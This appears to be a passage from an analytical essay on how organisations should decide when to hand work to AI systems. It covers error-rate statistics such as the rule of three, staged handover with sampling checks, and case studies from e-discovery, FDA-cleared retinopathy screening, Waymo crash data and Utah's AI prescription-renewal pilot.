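Whether to delegate also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. A moderately efficient worker who delegates without checking saves 2.5 units of effort and expects to lose 1.4 from the extra failures, so delegating makes sense for the worker. But the employer loses 2.6 units from those failures and gains only 0.75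 from the saved effort.

Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the worker's best choice from checking carefully to not checking at all. An employer who lets each worker decide may get far less review than it needs, even if every worker acts rationally. The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but it gives employers a good reason to set the delegation rule themselves and account for harm to clients in it.

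### How much a clean record proves

An evaluator who finds no severe errors still needs to know how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero.

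If a system completed all 220 public GDPval tasks without a severe error, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1.4 percent. At that rate, an organisation that sent 100,000 letters a year would send 1,400 with severe errors. If the graders noticed only half of the severe errors, the upper limit would rise to about 2.7 percent.

Showing that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without a severe error, or about 4,700 tasks in total if one occurs. Even a system that makes a severe error once in 2,000 tasks has just a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 without one.

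The limits are much weaker for a single profession, because GDPval has only five public tasks for each occupation. Five tasks without a severe error are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a severe-error rate of up to 45 percent. This figure comes from the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for samples this small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an exact expression for small medical studies, partly because it also works for other confidence levels.

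Claude Opus 5's 20 perfect attempts in Mercor's study were repeated attempts at four tasks. A model that can handle a particular set of accounts will probably do so every time, just as Astra omitted Anna's deadline every time. The limit would be 14 percent if the attempts counted as 20 separate tasks, and 53 percent if success depended only on the task, because they would then count as four. The true figure is probably between the two. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues group repeated attempts at the same task instead of counting them as new cases.

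A record with no severe errors may also be too much to expect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* examined liver problems in 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had occurred, the researchers could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group that did not receive the drug. Similarly, if a task is hard enough that people sometimes make severe errors, an AI will probably make some too, and an evaluator can learn more by comparing the two rates than by waiting for a record with none.

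### Objections to stricter rules

Low-stakes, reversible tasks need only a win rate, because estimating the harm from their errors would be more trouble than the errors themselves. But the same task may not be low-stakes or reversible at a larger scale. For example, it is easy to correct a mistake in an email to one colleague, but the same email can't be taken back once it has gone to 50,000 customers.

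An organisation can often use the expected-cost rule without knowing exactly what an error costs, which answers the further objection that its costs are guesses. Nobody knows the exact cost of an insulted customer or a missed deadline, but the organisation can calculate the break-even cost and ask someone experienced whether a typical error costs more. A tax adviser may not know whether an error would cost $20,000 or $40,000 but can still say that both are above a break-even cost of $6,000.

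Rules that don't state the cost of an error still assume one. For example, Zeinali and colleagues value a losing output at zero dollars, which treats dangerous advice as no worse than useless advice. If people can't agree on even a rough price for a harm, such as a death, the severity-tier rule is a better choice because it needs only a ranking of harms.

A ceiling can also block a system that is safer than people. Suppose a hospital sets a ceiling of 1 percent, and the AI errs in 2 percent of cases and the doctors in 4 percent. The doctors then keep the work and make twice as many errors as the AI would have. The hospital can avoid this by measuring the doctors on the same cases and setting the ceiling no lower than their error rate, unless there is a specific reason to be stricter. One such reason is that an AI system may repeat the same error across many patients before anyone notices.

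Demanding proof can have the same effect. Cho and Sun also tested their method on 1,676 especially hard questions. The answers released at the strictest threshold had an observed error rate of 1.48 percent, but with 800 expert checks the method never approved that threshold under a 5 percent ceiling. Many of the checks went to answers that only other thresholds would have released, leaving too few to prove the strictest one safe. With a 10 percent ceiling, the method approved it in 22 of 30 runs.

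The number of checks needed grows quickly as the true error rate approaches the ceiling. In Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 checks were enough when the error rate was 5 percentage points below the ceiling, but 16,300 were needed when the gap was 1 point. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth, because running the AI more often doesn't show whether experts would accept its answers.

If the AI really is safer, delay harms people. In the earlier example of a clinic network where AI would halve severe errors, each month of waiting means about 42 more severe errors. Some organisations could also never collect enough evidence. A firm that summarises 50 leases a week would need almost two years to collect 4,900 summaries, and by then its supplier would probably have replaced the model. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system expires when the model, its tools or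 its source documents change.

### Handing over in stages

Staged handover answers much of this objection, because an organisation can match the amount of unreviewed work to the evidence it has. At first, a person reviews every output. Each month, an expert also redoes a random sample from scratch to count the errors that reviewers miss. With GPT-5's figures, full review still saved money, not counting the cost of missed errors, so an organisation may get some of the benefit without waiting for proof.

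The rule of three then gives a limit on how much work can go out without review. After n clean checks, the severe-error rate is probably below 3/n, so

unreviewed tasks ≤ severe errors the organisation can tolerate × n / 3

If a law firm could tolerate one severe error, checking 300 summaries and finding no severe errors would justify leaving about 100 others unreviewed, and 3,000 such checks would justify leaving about 1,000. The firm can start with the summaries for which the AI reports the highest confidence and whose errors would do the least harm. It should keep checking a random sample of the unreviewed summaries, since a missed notice deadline may not lead to a complaint for years.

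The firm should decide the number of checks before it starts. An AI that makes severe errors in 1 percent of summaries has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 checks by luck. If the firm starts again after every failure, the chance that the AI passes at least once rises to about 40 percent by the tenth attempt. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by requiring a fresh set of cases whenever someone changes the review policy after seeing the results.

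The firm also needs to decide in advance when to reverse the handover. It might return all similar leases to full review after one severe error, but only check a larger sample after a run of mild ones. When the supplier updates the model, the firm should go back to full review until it has tested the new version. It can return to full review only if it still employs enough lawyers who can summarise a lease.

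## How courts, regulators and teaching hospitals allow delegation

Courts and regulators have had to decide whether machines may do work that professionals used to do, and teaching hospitals routinely decide how much a trainee doctor may do alone. The decisions described here relied on error rates, agreement with professionals or a supervisor's judgment, and none relied on how often graders preferred the machine's or the trainee's work.

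### Sorting three million emails

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Companies used to pay lawyers to read everything that might be relevant, or to read whatever a keyword search turned up. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, five women accused an advertising group of discriminating against female staff, and the evidence was among about three million emails. One of the defendants, the public relations firm MSL, wanted to use software to find it. The magistrate judge approved the plan in *Opinion and Order* (Peck, 2012). He believed it was the first time a court had approved this use of software.

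Senior lawyers first labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails, plus others they found by keyword, as relevant or irrelevant. The software learned from these labels and gave every email a score from 0 to 100. In each of seven further rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 more emails to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had discarded. The women's lawyers could see every email that MSL's lawyers had labelled, unless it was legally privileged.

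Peck wanted high recall (the share of relevant emails the search finds) and high precision (the share of the emails found that are relevant), but he set no minimum for either. MSL had proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 top-scoring emails, at a cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody knew yet how many important emails would fall below that cutoff.

The women's lawyers objected that the plan set no limit on how many relevant emails could turn up in the final sample. Peck preferred to wait for the results, and was prepared to weigh any omissions by severity. He wrote that a single "hot" email, meaning very strong evidence, might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

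The sample is a weak test for that purpose. It can estimate the share of relevant emails in the discarded pile to within two percentage points. Suppose the pile holds 2.9 million emails and 1 percent of the sample is relevant. The software then missed an estimated 29,000 relevant emails, and if it found 40,000, its recall is only 58 percent. If the pile contains 20 hot emails, the chance that the sample includes any of them is less than 2 percent.

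The comparison with people is the stronger part of Peck's argument. Reading three million emails would have cost too much, and he called it a myth that manual review is the gold standard. He cites a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a rail accident. They thought they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20 percent. In a 2010 study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, two computer systems agreed with an earlier human review at least as often as a second human review did. The earlier review contained mistakes, so the study measured agreement rather than accuracy.

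Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared machine-assisted searches with manual ones on the same requests. The machine-assisted searches averaged 77 percent recall and 85 percent precision, against 59 and 32 percent for the manual ones, and required people to read only 1.9 percent of the documents. But the researchers had picked the most successful machine-assisted entries from a research competition, some of them from Cormack's own team. The result shows what good software could do, and a law firm may get less from the product it buys.

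The women's lawyers also argued that MSL's lawyers had to certify that they had handed over everything. Peck replied that the rules didn't require this, and that no lawyer could honestly certify it for three million emails, whatever the search method, including human review.

A district judge upheld Peck's orders that April. According to *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), he ruled on procedural grounds and did not endorse the method generally. But the practice spread, and in 2015 Peck wrote in another case, *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, that courts would let a party use the method on its own documents if it wanted to.

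### An eye test that needs no eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnostic decision on its own in any field of medicine. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the images. The system then recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

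The developers fixed the pass marks before the trial. The system had to detect more than 85 percent of patients who had more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5 percent of those who didn't (its specificity). It achieved 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. Specialist graders determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images of the same eyes. The trial did not test whether eye doctors in ordinary practice would have reached 85 percent sensitivity.

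The result cleared the pass mark, but it doesn't prove that the system's true sensitivity is above 85 percent. Only 198 patients in the trial had the condition, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent.

Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 200 of them have the condition. The system will miss about 26 of the 200 and refer about 74 healthy patients unnecessarily. In Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, an FDA official points out that about half of patients with diabetes don't visit their eye doctor every year. If half of the 200 stay away, 100 go undiagnosed that year even if eye doctors never make a mistake. A pass mark of 95 percent would have kept this test off the market and left those patients without one. The case for using the test is weaker for patients who already see a specialist every year and would stop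 going if they took it.

The measure accounts for severity only at the cut-off between mild and more serious disease. Above that cut-off, missing a patient with moderate damage counts as much as missing one close to losing their sight. The follow-up rule limits the harm, because retinopathy usually develops slowly and a missed patient should be back in a year. If each test were independent, only 1.6 percent of patients with the condition would be missed twice in a row. The real figure is probably higher, because the same software tests the same eyes both times.

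The FDA also kept the task narrow. According to Innolitics' *K213037* (2022), the system may be used only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. It gives no result if the images are too poor, which happened with about 4 percent of patients in the trial. When the company updated the software in 2022, it tested the new version on stored data from the original trial and got almost the same figures. Retesting on old data takes less work than running a new trial, but each reuse makes it easier to tune the software to those particular patients.

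The main benefit so far is that more people get tested. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 164 young people with diabetes, whose age group was outside the authorized use. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed an eye exam, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor.

### Waymo's crashes, by severity

Driverless taxis provide the largest body of evidence on severe errors. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same places. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

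| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo does better than human drivers at every severity level, so these figures meet the severity-tier rule without anyone having to put a price on an injury. In the most severe category, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could explain part of the gap, but even the top of the 95 percent range for Waymo's rate is about 15 percent of the human rate.

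The choice of human drivers is easier to criticise. The baseline includes everyone who drives on the local roads, including drunk and distracted drivers. A passenger who doesn't take a Waymo will probably ride with a taxi driver or drive sober, and either may be safer than average. Waymo acknowledges that it can't compare its cars with those drivers, because nobody publishes how many miles they cover. The size of the gap makes this less of a problem, since the alternative driver would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used a tougher baseline, people driving the newest cars, and found 90 percent fewer injury claims against Waymo over 25 million miles.

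Another objection concerns unreported crashes. Waymo has to report every injury, but human drivers don't, so the company raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes it assumes never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the difference in injury crashes would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

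Deaths are still too rare to analyse separately. US drivers overall have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about three over the distance Waymo has driven. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths would only just show that Waymo's cars were safer. A regulator that insisted on separate proof about deaths would have had to keep driverless taxis off the road until about now, and hundreds of injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened.

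In August 2023, California regulators let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, before anyone could have shown that its cars' rate of serious crashes differed from that of human drivers. The cars had driven no more than about 7 million miles without a driver, and people would have had only one or two serious crashes over that distance. Waymo says it judges whether software is ready from tests and a written safety case, then uses crash data to check that judgment.

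Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The error had little effect on the injury figures. Cameras on the school district's buses revealed it, and it affected the whole fleet because every car ran the same software.

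### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The system covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) lists painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs among the exclusions, and says a human doctor has to write the first prescription.

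The programme hands over the work in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after. The AI then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its rules require it. If the first 250 contained no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. If all 1,250 contained none, the limit would be about 0.24 percent. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the first stage as 250 patients, without mentioning groups. That would be a much weaker check, since 250 renewals across 192 drugs average little more than one per drug.

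The evidence that persuaded the state came from a different task. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic's AI chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99 percent of urgent-care video consultations. The diagnoses matched in only four out of five, so either many different diagnoses led to the same treatment or the test for matching plans was loose. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is also very different from deciding whether a heart drug is still safe after a year.

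Agreement on actual renewals was lower at first. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. So in about 6.5 percent of all cases, the AI recommended renewal and the physician disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months in, gives a rough measure of severity. It reports no serious incidents and rates every disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

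By September the company was reporting 97 percent agreement and no adverse events. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the state's data, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. The data cover 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. That is at least 2.2 percent if they reviewed only the completed requests, or 0.6 percent if they reviewed all 2,317. The 13 disagreements are more informative than the absence of adverse events, because zero events in 600 renewals is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5 percent.

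Agreement rates, like overall accuracy in triage, can hide the most dangerous mistakes. If physicians would renew 95 percent of requests, a system that approved every request would agree with them 95 percent of the time. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also go along with it, as reviewers did in the automation bias experiments. The reviewers for the early figures worked for the company.

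A reviewer who sees only what the AI saw will miss the same things. Some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues, who wrote in a medical journal that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results.

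The state's best defence is to compare the AI with clinicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the AI's lack of a full health record against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, because a busy doctor may approve a refill without opening the record. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This suggests that the AI's decisions are about as typical as a physician's, but its disagreements with reviewers could still be more dangerous than the reviewers' disagreements with one another.

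The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. The state has since removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements on health records and recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's data. The state also extended its pilots to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth in October (Stevens, 2026).

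### How hospitals learn to trust a trainee

Hospitals can't wait for a trainee doctor to complete 3,000 cases without a severe error. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors instead decide task by task how much independence to give a trainee. He called tasks such as prescribing drugs and handing over a patient at the end of a shift "entrustable professional activities".

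For each task, the supervisor chooses one of five levels: the trainee may watch only, do the task with the supervisor in the room, do it with the supervisor quickly available, do it alone, or supervise others. The same trainee might admit patients alone at night but need the supervisor in the room when she inserts a chest drain.

Kennedy and colleagues (2008) found that supervisors deciding whether a trainee is ready to work independently look for conscientiousness, truthfulness and awareness of their own limits, as well as skill. A truthful trainee admits that she forgot to check the potassium level instead of guessing that it was normal, and one who knows her limits calls for help when she is unsure, even at three in the morning.

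Supervisors make these decisions without a numerical threshold, and some trust trainees more readily than others do. They also see only some of a trainee's work. But they can ask the trainee to explain her reasoning, and they can withdraw her independence the next day.

Gin and colleagues (2025) proposed applying entrustment to AI tools in medical education, for jobs such as screening applications to medical school. They would judge a tool on its ability, integrity and benevolence, and choose a level of supervision for each task. The State of Utah lists a similar idea for patient care, a licence for AI, as one long-term possibility. The licence would involve training evaluated by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and enforcement by the state's licensing division. Neither proposal has yet produced results showing whether it works.

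The task-by-task approach also works well for AI, but a few good cases don't show that an AI system has good sense in general. A supervisor who has watched a trainee handle ten unusual cases sensibly can expect her to cope with the eleventh, but an AI system can fail on a small variation of a case it has just handled correctly, as ChatGPT Health did when normal laboratory results made its crisis banner disappear.

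A digital residency could at least measure whether an AI system asks for help when it should:

help-seeking rate = cases passed to a person that needed one / all cases that needed one

To calculate this, physicians have to review a sample of the cases the AI kept, without seeing its decision. The 13 renewals that two physicians rejected in Utah are such cases. The agreement figures don't show how many other doubtful requests the AI correctly escalated.

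### Where the measures were too weak or too strict

| Decision | Main measure | Threshold | Comparison with people | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Recall and precision | None set in advance | Studies of manual review | "Hot" documents, judged afterwards |
| Eye test | Sensitivity and specificity | 85% and 82.5% | None in the trial | Only at the cut-off for referral |
| Driverless taxis | Crashes per million miles | None based on crash rates | All local drivers | Separate rates by severity |
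| Prescription renewals | Agreement with physicians | 250 reviews, then 1,000 | Physicians' agreement with one another | Risk grade for each disagreement |
| Trainee doctors | Supervisor's judgment | A level of supervision for each task | The standard expected of a qualified doctor | Stricter supervision for riskier tasks |

The machines' tasks had clear outcomes, such as whether an eye has retinopathy or a car crashes, so evaluators could count errors directly and more easily do without a win rate. With a memo or a care plan, experts first have to decide what counts as an error, as NOHARM's physicians did.

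Waymo's measure is the most useful for deciding whether to delegate because it separates crashes by severity and compares them with human drivers' crashes. It became available only after the cars had driven many millions of miles. Utah is where Waymo was in 2023, with too few cases to measure severe harm, but it doesn't have to wait for more. A physician can examine the record of a wrong renewal the same week, so the state could have independent physicians decide a few thousand requests from the full medical record and compare their severe errors with the AI's.

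None of these decisions set in advance a numerical limit on severe errors like the one aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures. The FDA came closest, but its 85 percent threshold did not separate missed cases by severity. A separate threshold for patients close to losing their sight would have protected them better than a higher overall one, without necessarily denying the test to patients who had no other.
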